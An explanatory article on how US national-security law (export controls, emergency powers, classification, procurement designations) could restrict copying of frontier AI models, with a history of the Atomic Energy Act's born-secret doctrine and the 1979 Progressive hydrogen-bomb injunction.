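# Government use of national-security powers to restrict replication of frontier AI systems

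## What it takes to copy a frontier model, and which state powers apply

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Training takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has this file can run the model. Replication means obtaining a model of equal or near-equal capability without the original developer's permission or help, either by copying the weights or by producing different weights that perform similarly.

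Governments want to prevent some of this copying, partly because a model that can find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. American officials also treat their country's lead over China in AI as a matter of national security. The US government's legal tools are mostly old, and include export controls, secrecy law, emergency economic powers and rules on what the government may buy. Congress wrote almost all of them for other things, such as machine tools, weapon designs and wartime factories. Whether any of them can stop a model from being copied depends a good deal on how the copy is made.

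### Four routes to a copy

The most direct way to copy a frontier model is to take its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. The thief needs access to the developer's servers, through a break-in or an employee with the right permissions. The stolen model needs no further training, and running it for a modest number of users takes a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Foreign intelligence services and insiders are the most likely to try. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for download.

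Copying a model through its answers is slower. This method, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on the other's abilities. The copier needs a customer account (in practice many accounts, since developers watch for bulk querying), a reasonable model to start from, and a moderate number of chips, all of which a competent small laboratory can manage. The result is usually a partial copy, strongest on the kinds of questions the copier asked. In a 2026 report on how Chinese actors obtain AI technology, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party listed the extraction of frontier capabilities alongside chip smuggling.

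A rival can also rebuild the model from what people know. Laboratories and universities publish a great deal about how to design and train these systems. Companies hold back some details, such as the mix of training data, the failed experiments and the many small fixes that keep a long training run from collapsing, but engineers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. This route needs skilled people more than anything else, and they are not especially scarce outside the United States. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, counts human capital and data among China's advantages.

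Turning knowledge into weights still requires a training run. A company with enough chips can retrain from scratch even with little inside knowledge, by paying for more failed attempts, but very few can afford this. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, called computing power the likely decisive factor in the competition with China. According to the National Law Review, a legal trade publication, the United States and China together account for roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. The House committee found that Chinese firms still get access to advanced chips by buying them lawfully, smuggling them, and renting them through the cloud. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes cloud rental as now a path of least resistance for restricted buyers.

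Real projects mix these routes. A laboratory may hire a rival's engineers, distil some of the rival's answers and train on rented chips at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute the speed of catching up to any one cause. The National Law Review reports that the US government's AI evaluators judged one Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, and in July found another comparable to an American model about six months old. Those figures measure the gap between the models, not how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from copying.

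### What export controls reach

The main American tool is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In the U.S. Code, *§ 4812. Authority of the President* requires the president to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items within US jurisdiction. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

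An exporter applying those rules first checks whether the item is within their scope. BIS's *Part 734* covers every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain American content or were made with American technology, apart from a list of exclusions. An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence, so the exporter next looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines the destinations that require a licence. Items within scope but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. Model weights have had their own entry, ECCN 4E091, since January 2025, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce that entry.

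A licence requirement can depend on the customer or the purpose as well as the item. ECRA tells the Commerce Department to keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and an exporter may need a licence to supply them even with something that isn't on any list of goods. The statute also covers what Americans do, wherever they are, but only in named fields: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapon precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The last of these matters most for AI. An American engineer could need a licence to help a foreign intelligence service train a model, but would not need one on this ground to help an American start-up.

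BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can count as a release, and so can a look at a screen that reveals the technology. U.S. citizens, permanent residents and refugees with protected status do not count as foreign persons. The rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so whether it covers model weights depends on whether they are more like a technical document or a compiled program. BIS placed the weights in ECCN 4E091 in the technology group of its control list, but the classification of other weights is less clear.

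Most frontier models sit on servers in the United States, and foreign customers use them over the internet. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that access to a capability then crosses the border while the technology does not, and that lawyers still dispute whether existing authority covers this. Commerce acted as if it did in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models. Members of Congress have meanwhile introduced bills to settle the point. One covers remote access to chips, and another would give BIS authority over exports of AI systems (both are described in American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*). These bills are some evidence that their sponsors think the present law is uncertain, or at least worth strengthening.

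BIS can require an export licence without first writing a rule. ECRA lets it notify a person "individually by specific notice", in what is called an is-informed letter. The letter is private, takes effect at once and requires no public comment. In April 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, received one covering its H20 chip for China and took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public trace was the company's own securities filing, the National Law Review notes. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, BIS increasingly relies on such letters, so requirements can appear and vanish at short notice. The letter's weakness in restricting replication is that it binds only the company that receives it, so a letter to one developer about its own model puts no duty on a competitor building an equivalent.

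Congress foresaw that others might build equivalents. ECRA requires a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign item is available in sufficient quantity to make an American control ineffective. For "emerging and foundational technologies", a category whose contents the U.S. Code leaves to an interagency committee, officials must take public comment and consider how far the technology has developed abroad, whether a control would work, and how it would affect development at home. But the same section also lets officials impose interim controls by informing a person directly. This is faster, so an agency in a hurry has little reason to choose the longer process.

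The largest gap in the export control system is a deliberate exclusion for published material. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. Some encryption software and files ready to load into a machine that makes guns remain controlled, but neither exception mentions model weights. Export licensing therefore doesn't apply to an open-weight model after release, or to the research papers someone would use to rebuild a model.

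The rules are less clear about first release. According to an older set of official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". BIS has since removed that supplement. The current rules still protect submission to a journal or conference, but they define published material as material that someone "has" already made available, so a lawyer could argue over whether the upload itself is the first publication or the last export before it.

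American controls work best when other countries adopt them too. The main forum for coordinating this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common control lists without a treaty. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 makes those lists binding law in an annex, and Britain has its own list under the Export Control Order 2008. Both cover electronic transfers of software and technology, and both exempt information in the public domain. Both also let officials require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter of a military or weapons-related end use, which is close to an is-informed letter. Neither has a general counterpart to the deemed export. As of the end of 2025, none of the three lists appears to have named model weights; the EU's revision that autumn added quantum computers and chipmaking equipment but not weights. Adding weights to the Wassenaar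 lists would require consensus among its members, which include Russia. If the State Department proposes an emerging technology and the group fails to list it within three years, ECRA lets the responsible American agency decide whether national security warrants keeping the control unilaterally.

### Classification, emergency powers and procurement

The government ordinarily cannot classify a model that a company trained with its own money on its own chips, however dangerous the model may be. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify information only if it "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government, and such a model does not meet that condition. Its subject matter could be eligible, because the order's list of eligible subjects includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The order also bars classification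 of basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

If a company builds a special version of its model for a military customer, officials can classify that version, but the commercial model stays unclassified. A contractor who originates something that seems to need classifying must protect it while the agency takes up to 30 days to decide.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest. The U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* exempts several things from this power, including the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, such as films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

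A file of weights is information in a digital format, and IEEPA's list of exempt examples is open-ended, so a developer could claim the exemption. The claim would also affect export controls under ECRA, which bars Commerce from controlling anything that IEEPA exempts. The government would answer that the listed examples are things people read, watch or listen to, while weights are a working part of a machine. It would also cite a carve-out for exports controlled under the old export statute, though Congress repealed that statute in 2018 and never corrected the cross-reference. A court would probably still side with the government, because if every digital file were exempt, Commerce could hardly control software or technical data, and Congress passed ECRA partly to let it do so.

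The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers and allocate materials, services and facilities to national defence. In principle, he could steer scarce chips towards one developer and so away from another, but the Act is better suited to making a company supply something than to banning an activity. The administration threatened to use it to compel supply in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Lawfare, a site on national-security law, reported that by the end of the week of the threat, the administration had apparently dropped it and turned to a supply-chain-risk designation.

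That designation is a power over government purchasing, and it rests on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude a company from contracts for the military's most sensitive information systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, according to Just Security. Section 4713 of title 41 can extend to other federal contracts. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban on 27 August 2026, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September. The government may therefore keep the company's products out of Pentagon systems.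 A designation can deprive a developer of public money and might deter some private customers, but it doesn't restrict anyone from training, copying or publishing a model.

### A copy made at home

Export law governs transfers abroad and to foreign persons. BIS states that sending technology or software from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person is not an export. A citizen who trains a powerful model domestically, with lawfully bought chips and American colleagues, therefore needs no export licence for the training. Statutes that impose secrecy on the knowledge itself, however, can apply to such a person. The Atomic Energy Act does this for nuclear weapons, where the "born secret" doctrine covers even private discoveries, and patent law does it for inventions whose publication would harm national security. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI models.

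Suppose a start-up in Seattle sets out to match a rival's frontier model and give the result away. Twenty-four of its thirty engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the other six are foreign nationals on work visas.

Suppose a start-up begins copying a rival's frontier model by hiring three of the rival's employees. The rival can sue over trade secrets, and prosecutors can charge theft if the recruits brought files with them, but neither action depends on a national-security power. Export law applies when the recruits explain the rival's methods to six colleagues on visas, since each explanation releases technology to a foreign person. Whether that release needs a licence depends on the Commerce Control List, which seems to have no entry for general know-how about training language models. If the Bureau of Industry and Security has sent the rival an is-informed letter imposing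 a licence requirement, that letter does not bind the start-up.

The engineers then read published papers and ask the rival's model several hundred thousand questions through an ordinary customer account. The EAR do not cover the papers. They also do not cover most of the answers, which fall outside the regulations' definition of "technology", and in this case both the buyer and the seller are American companies. The rival's terms of service probably forbid the practice, but that restriction is contractual.

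If a start-up trains its copy in a data centre in Oregon, no chip leaves the country, so the chip controls do not apply. The Defense Production Act would matter only if the president wanted the same computing capacity for defence work. Officials cannot classify the new weights under Executive Order 13526, because the government did not produce them and does not own or control them. If a foreign investor holds shares in the company, that may satisfy IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest, but the president would still need an emergency with a foreign source and would have to show that the exemption for informational materials does not apply.

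The government has the most power at this point. BIS can send the start-up its own is-informed letter, requiring a licence before it sends the weights abroad or gives the six visa holders access to them. The start-up would have to lock out a fifth of its engineers or stop work, and it might have only hours to decide.

If the start-up instead uploads the weights to a public website before any letter arrives, the weights become published, the EAR cease to apply, and the thousands of people who download them in the first afternoon can pass them on to anyone. If a letter arrived an hour before the upload, the government would argue that the upload was an unlicensed export. The start-up would reply that the regulations exclude published software and that a ban on publishing is a prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it takes place), which American courts presume unconstitutional.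 If the government won, a judge could punish the company, but the copies would remain in circulation.

If the start-up had employed no foreign nationals and sold the finished model only to Americans, BIS would have had no export to license at any step.

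## Private nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act, 1946–2001

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act that replaced it, make certain nuclear knowledge secret regardless of who discovers it or who paid for the work. A company that employs only citizens and sells only to Americans can therefore still break the law by telling an employee or customer what it has found. Of all American laws, this one comes closest to stopping private replication at home. Officials applied it to private research only a handful of times, and no research company fought them in court, so the record consists mostly of official requests that companies either complied with or negotiated over.

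### Secret from the moment of discovery

The Act calls the protected knowledge Restricted Data. The 1954 version defines this as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified. The federal regulation on private access to Restricted Data, which FindLaw reproduces, uses the same definition. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data. In *About the blog*, on the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes that breadth as deliberate, since Congress could have written "all data created by the government" and chose not to.

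Officials call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information fitting the definition is secret from its origin, and officials can decide only whether to release it. Under an executive order, by contrast, information becomes classified only when an official decides that it is secret. The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people who lack authorisation, but it does not forbid anyone to work it out. Quist notes the odd consequence that a discoverer without a clearance might have no right to keep his own results.

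Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the act, in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators then had trouble separating the two. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, while they were still working on the bill, and the final text covered nearly everything.

The 1946 Act left little room for business, and a company could generally see Restricted Data only if it needed them for defence work. By 1954 Congress wanted commercial nuclear power, and the 1954 Act let companies own and run reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear energy. It also let the AEC declassify data whose publication posed no "undue risk" to national security, a looser test than the 1946 Act's requirement that publication have no adverse effect on it.

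The new Act still did not expressly provide for sharing secrets with firms that had purely commercial aims, so in April 1955 the AEC used its administrative powers to create access permits. A company with a permit could obtain Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy and apply them in its own business, subject to clearances and security rules. Permits brought private researchers into the field, and also let the AEC know who many of them were and set the terms on which they worked.

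Under the Act's present text, someone who passes on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who passes it on with only reason to believe that it will be used in that way faces up to ten years. The government can also ask a court for an injunction before any disclosure takes place, but it seldom had to. In March 1950, according to Quist, the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut part of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

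### Gas centrifuges: the AEC ends private work

Natural uranium contains too little of its fissile form for most power reactors or for a bomb, and enrichment raises that share. In the 1960s the United States enriched uranium in three enormous government plants, which had cost about $2 billion. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, was expected to do the same job in much smaller buildings with far less electricity, which attracted companies and worried the AEC.

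Seaborg (1988), who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, gives an insider's account in *Introduction to the Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg*. In 1959 the agency concluded that a centrifuge plant could be small enough to run in secret. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that officials then warned that determined countries might do so. In July 1960 the AEC persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge programmes. It also tightened security at the American firms in its own programme, and the Commerce Department's export list covered centrifuges and their parts.

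American companies could still do centrifuge research, but they had little prospect of selling anything. General Electric and Allied Chemical, partners in a joint venture, told Seaborg they could not explain to their boards how successful development would lead to a business. In April 1964 Seaborg asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and William Foster, the head of the arms-control agency, how much it was worth to delay the technology's spread. Foster wanted to keep every control. McNamara thought the United States could slow the spread but not prevent it, and that slowing it was worthwhile. He also wanted the United States to offer enriched uranium on attractive terms, so that other countries would have less reason to develop centrifuges.

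Seaborg argued for letting the firms continue because an efficient American industry, under strict security, might make foreign centrifuges uneconomic and so discourage other countries from building them. Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, doubted that private firms should be in the field at all. China's nuclear tests then increased alarm about proliferation, and the commissioners reluctantly came to agree with Holifield. On 9 March 1967 they told his committee that private work should stop while government work continued. Only one committee member, Craig Hosmer, argued hard for industry, and he gave way.

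Five days later the commissioners told W. R. Grace and Electro-Nucleonics that private centrifuge work was over. Quist counts four companies that the AEC asked to stop in this period. All four held access permits, and all complied. Formally, this was a request to permit holders, not a court order. Refusing would have gained the companies little, because anything they discovered would have been Restricted Data and they could not have sold enriched uranium without a plant that the AEC was willing to license.

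Electro-Nucleonics wrote to Seaborg on the day it got the news. It said the decision would cut the value of its stock by about $10 million and hinted that it would hold the AEC responsible. The AEC later helped the company find biological uses for its knowledge of centrifuges. The company could also still work on uranium centrifuges for the government, and by 1973 it had an AEC contract to develop components.

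The ban did not last. In their 1973 article *Supplying enriched uranium*, Abajian and Fishman report that the government had changed its mind about two years earlier and now wanted private industry to build the next enrichment plants. Seven companies, including Electro-Nucleonics, obtained access to classified enrichment technology and permission to do their own research. Both writers worked for Electro-Nucleonics, one as its chairman, and so had good reason to complain about government control. But they objected fairly specifically to the AEC's secrecy about detailed cost figures, without which investors could not easily plan a billion-dollar plant.

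The ban did not stop Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which agreed in 1970 to pool their programmes and had three pilot plants under construction by 1973. It is hard to say how much the American firms lost by being shut out for four years, because the AEC's own programme continued throughout.

### KMS Industries: permission to continue

Laser fusion is an attempt to produce energy by using lasers to heat and compress a small amount of hydrogen fuel. Some of the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb, so a small company's plan for a power source became a national security question.

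The plan came from Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who consulted for KMS Industries. According to Scienceline, a science magazine, he told the government about his work in October 1969. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein 2008), he recalled that AEC security staff came to see him that year, told him the work was classified and instructed him to stop. He and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, took the matter to the commissioners. Seaborg eventually decided in their favour, and KMS reached an agreement with the AEC that let the company continue at its own expense and under the AEC's secrecy rules.

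It is debatable whether this was purely private research. Brueckner had consulted for Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, in 1953 and knew about hydrogen-bomb design. He had also done early fusion calculations with public money, which he recalled coming from the AEC but Scienceline attributed to the Defense Department. A Los Alamos scientist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied this, but conceded in the interview that his knowledge of the bomb had probably influenced his early designs. The AEC therefore had a better claim to his work than it would have had to a complete outsider's ideas.

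KMS could hire scientists, build a laser and run experiments. Its subsidiary KMS Fusion dates from 1971, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Siegel and an outside investor, Burmah Oil, provided the money, and the laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had about 40 scientists. Brueckner's papers suggest that all of them had to be American citizens. The company could not freely publish details, and a patent application Brueckner filed in July 1970 was not granted until October 1981.

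Secrecy also put KMS at a disadvantage to its rivals in the government's laboratories. In 1972 scientists at Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, published an article on laser fusion that included points Brueckner had been unable to make because they were classified. He was upset, though he told Wellerstein that he could not blame the scientists. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith when an agency both does research and decides what its private competitors may say.

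In May 1974 KMS produced the first thermonuclear neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, and then started asking the AEC for money. Brueckner returned to his university that year, and Siegel died in 1975 while testifying to Congress. Brueckner said the AEC's intervention delayed the work by only a few months and called Seaborg fair, although Wellerstein notes that letters from the time are less friendly. The project failed as a business mainly because the fuel did not ignite as the calculations had predicted. The Energy Department declassified most of this line of research in the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

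### SILEX: classification by public notice

By 1998 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy powers, had faced years of criticism for claiming control over private ideas. That year it adopted a rule that only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The official had to make the decision personally and in writing, and the department had to announce it publicly.

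Secretary Spencer Abraham made the first such decision in June 2001. It concerned SILEX, a laser uranium-enrichment process that the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing since 1992. USEC, which ran the American enrichment plants, had bought the rights to develop it in 1996. The notice in the Federal Register (2001), which takes up less than a column, identifies the process and says that "certain elements" of it are now Restricted Data, but does not specify which.

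Neither company objected. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the government-secrecy newsletter Secrecy News, quotes an official who said the classification had been "non-adversarial". USEC had been a government corporation until 1998 and still depended on federal licences, so it had little reason to contest the decision. Silex Systems was outside the United States, so an American declaration alone had limited force over it. The two governments had arranged in 1999 to cooperate on Silex's process.

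The companies could continue their work as long as they protected the classified parts. USEC dropped out in 2003, and General Electric later took over the American side. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a General Electric and Hitachi venture to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over objections from arms-control groups including FAS that the process would make proliferation easier. The venture never built the plant. The born-secret rule kept details from the public but did not stop development, and a different agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used its licensing power to decide whether a plant could operate.

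SILEX was probably not the first private invention to be classified. Secrecy News once called it unique, then corrected itself. A serving classification director remembered at least one other case, involving a different laser process, and a former director recalled that some of the KMS technology had also been classified. The serving director also pointed to a 1972 notice in which the AEC told "any person" working on isotope separation to report a method once it had been shown to work, so that the agency could give guidance on secrecy.

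That notice deals with a practical weakness in the born-secret doctrine. Information may become secret automatically, but officials cannot protect it until they know it exists. The people best placed to tell them are the inventors whose work may then become unpublishable. The AEC learned about KMS from Brueckner himself, and a less cooperative inventor would have had more time before the agency found out.

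### What secrecy achieved, and what control of uranium achieved

Secrecy can delay a rival when very few people know the secret. The best nuclear example predates the Act. In 1940 American scientists agreed among themselves, without a government order, to withhold sensitive papers on fission, including one on a material that would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected the same material after a faulty measurement and spent the war trying to obtain a scarcer alternative. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. But a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus, and correctly concluded that the work had become secret.

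The centrifuge was a much poorer candidate for secrecy. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had described his design in an unclassified American report in 1960, before the allied controls took effect. The negotiations over those controls then leaked. The National Security Archive says that a front-page story in the *New York Times* that October and reports elsewhere made the technology's potential better known around the world. After that, secrecy could protect only improvements to the design.

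The most damaging loss came from inside the classified European programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972 and saw secret centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The AEC's 1967 decision to shut out American companies had no bearing on this loss. Neither did the born-secret doctrine, because the Dutch already treated the designs Khan took as secret.

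Even so, few countries enriched uranium in the fifteen years after Zippe's report, and secrecy was only one of several reasons. Governments owned the enrichment plants. For two decades the AEC was essentially the only supplier of enriched uranium in the non-communist world, and countries that could buy fuel from it had less reason to spend heavily on making their own, as McNamara had foreseen. A private inventor with a complete centrifuge design would still have needed uranium, specialised parts and a licence. Later, international inspectors could count material and visit plants, which is much easier than finding out what an engineer knows.

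Khan's career suggests that secrecy delayed the spread of the technology, perhaps by several years for the better machines, but that control over material and plants did more to keep private companies and most countries out of the field. He had the stolen designs by 1975, and Pakistan would probably have taken longer without them. But Pakistan still had to buy parts and equipment abroad for years, often from European firms. Each purchase gave governments another chance to stop the programme, and they missed many of these chances because their export controls were patchy. For AI, the nearest equivalent to controlling uranium is controlling the advanced chips needed for training.

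KMS and SILEX are weaker evidence on whether secrecy prevents copying. Laser fusion did not work well enough at the time for anyone to gain much by copying it. SILEX has gone a long time without a known foreign copy, but the difficulty of the process may explain this as much as classification does, since it also went a long time without a commercial plant.

### A born-secret rule for AI

Some proposals for AI would, like the Atomic Energy Act, apply to private work inside the United States. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the State Department, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. The ban would apply to a company even if it had no public money or foreign staff. It would be narrower than the Act's Restricted Data rules because it would cover only the weights, so researchers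 could still discuss how they made the model.

The investor Marc Andreessen has attributed a much broader idea to the Biden administration. In a December 2024 podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said that officials he met in Washington that May told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government expected to work closely with two or three large companies. When he objected that the mathematics of AI was already taught everywhere, they replied, by his account, that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to this mathematics.

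Andreessen did not name the officials. He invests in AI start-ups and was explaining why he had come to support Donald Trump, so he was not a neutral witness. His account also conflicts with the administration's published policy. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open-weight models and advised against restricting them for the time being. The officials may still have said something like this, perhaps as a remark about what was legally possible, but there is no public evidence of a plan to do it.

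The remark he reports is about half right as history. The government did take parts of applied nuclear science out of open discussion, and for a few years it ended private centrifuge research. But classified work continued in government laboratories, KMS got permission to carry on, and universities went on teaching nuclear physics. The 1946 Act's language was broad, but it also included a power to release information, which the AEC and its successors used a great deal.

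A comparable AI statute would first have to define the knowledge it covered. The definition of Restricted Data is broad, but it is tied to atomic weapons and special nuclear material, which few people need. Developers use the same methods to train dangerous models as they do to train translation software and customer-service assistants. If the definition were "all data concerning frontier models", it would cover much of ordinary computer science. If it covered only the weights of models above some level of capability, rivals could still share the training methods and make their own weights. McMahon's draft had the same difficulty with basic and technical information in 1945, when far fewer people worked in the field.

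Deciding when secrecy should begin would be another problem. Nuclear engineers can usually recognize a new enrichment process, but AI developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, by which time dozens of employees and perhaps a cloud provider have had access. Congress could make weights secret only once tests showed a listed capability, but then it would need to require the tests and specify who must report the results. It could instead base secrecy on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easier to check beforehand, but this would miss dangerous models that developers had found a way to train with less computing power.

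The statute would also need rules for people who already had the restricted knowledge. The 1998 nuclear regulations let officials classify new information in a previously declassified area only if that information has not spread widely in public. A similar limit for AI would exempt most of the research literature. Without that limit, thousands of engineers who lacked clearances would hold newly classified information, and Congress would have to decide whether they could keep working and whether foreign employees could get permits. Companies would want to know, as Electro-Nucleonics did in 1967, who would cover their losses if the government stopped a project.

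The born-secret label would have little direct effect on foreign laboratories. Quist reads the Atomic Energy Act as covering even nuclear information that originates abroad, but protecting SILEX in Australia required that country's cooperation. China would be very unlikely to classify its own laboratories' discoveries to comply with an American statute. An AI law could keep an American company from publishing a method that a Chinese company publishes a day later.

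American courts might not accept such a law either. Secrecy News wrote in 2001 that no court had tested the constitutionality of secrecy controls on private information. The companies in all three cases had reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and none forced a ruling. An AI developer whose whole business depended on publishing its weights would have more reason to sue. The government took only one private party to court for refusing to comply with controls on Restricted Data, the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

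## The 1979 injunction against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had no security clearance. Over about six months he read encyclopedias and other open literature, visited weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, and interviewed government employees, usually telling them who he was and what he wanted to find out. By the end he had an account of how a hydrogen bomb works.

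In *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999), Morland says he and the editors thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about weapons. They also believed any disarmament agreement would have to rely on controlling nuclear materials, because information could not be controlled. They knew the Atomic Energy Act was in tension with the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press, and they were willing to provoke a test case.

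### The government goes to court

George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw a draft of the article, urged the magazine not to print it and then sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors delivered their own copy to the department on 27 February 1979 and asked officials to check its technical accuracy.

Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that officials concluded a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. On 2 March they offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer of Morland's limited background could so easily find out such an important secret. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless the government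 promptly got a court order, and the government sued the next day.

Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and heard full argument on 26 March. He relied on written affidavits, without cross-examination, and took some evidence in closed session. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign secrecy agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances and so could not tell their clients everything they had learned about the case.

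### The rule against prior restraint

American courts are much more reluctant to forbid a publication in advance than to punish it afterwards. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. The court held that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication, and that officials who felt wronged could sue for libel. It accepted a few exceptions, including wartime information such as the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of troops.

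Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to block publication by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it and that the government had not met its burden. The Court did not say what would have been enough, and the justices gave different answers in their separate opinions. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunction against the press. William Brennan ruled out any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture", though he left open whether the government could block information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

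Lawyers usually quote Potter Stewart's test from *New York Times v. United States*, that disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979), a newspaper column written while the Progressive case was pending, treats these words as the Supreme Court's holding. Warren more accurately called them the test of two justices, since only Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. The test is still demanding. White was confident that publishing some of the Vietnam documents would do substantial damage, but he voted against the injunction.

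### Why Warren granted the injunction

Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not settle the case before him. The Vietnam study contained historical information at least three years old. The government had shown little harm from it beyond embarrassment (White's opinion suggests the harm was greater). And in 1979, unlike in 1971, the government could point to a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which provides for injunctions against disclosing Restricted Data.

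The statute mattered because some justices in the 1971 majority had been troubled by the lack of one. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Stewart and Thurgood Marshall both argued that the court should not give the executive broad power to censor without specific guidance from Congress.

Goodale, an executive of the New York Times Company, thought that the Atomic Energy Act did not apply to the press because it never uses the word "publish". Douglas had made the same argument about the Espionage Act in 1971, noting that several of its sections mention publishing separately from communicating, so Congress knew the difference. Warren rejected this argument in one sentence, saying he was convinced that the Atomic Energy Act's words "communicates, transmits or discloses" covered printing in a magazine. That is the more natural reading of "disclose".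 Goodale's argument was stronger for the Espionage Act, because the Senate had debated and rejected a clause on publishing, and he admitted that he had not researched the history of the Atomic Energy Act.

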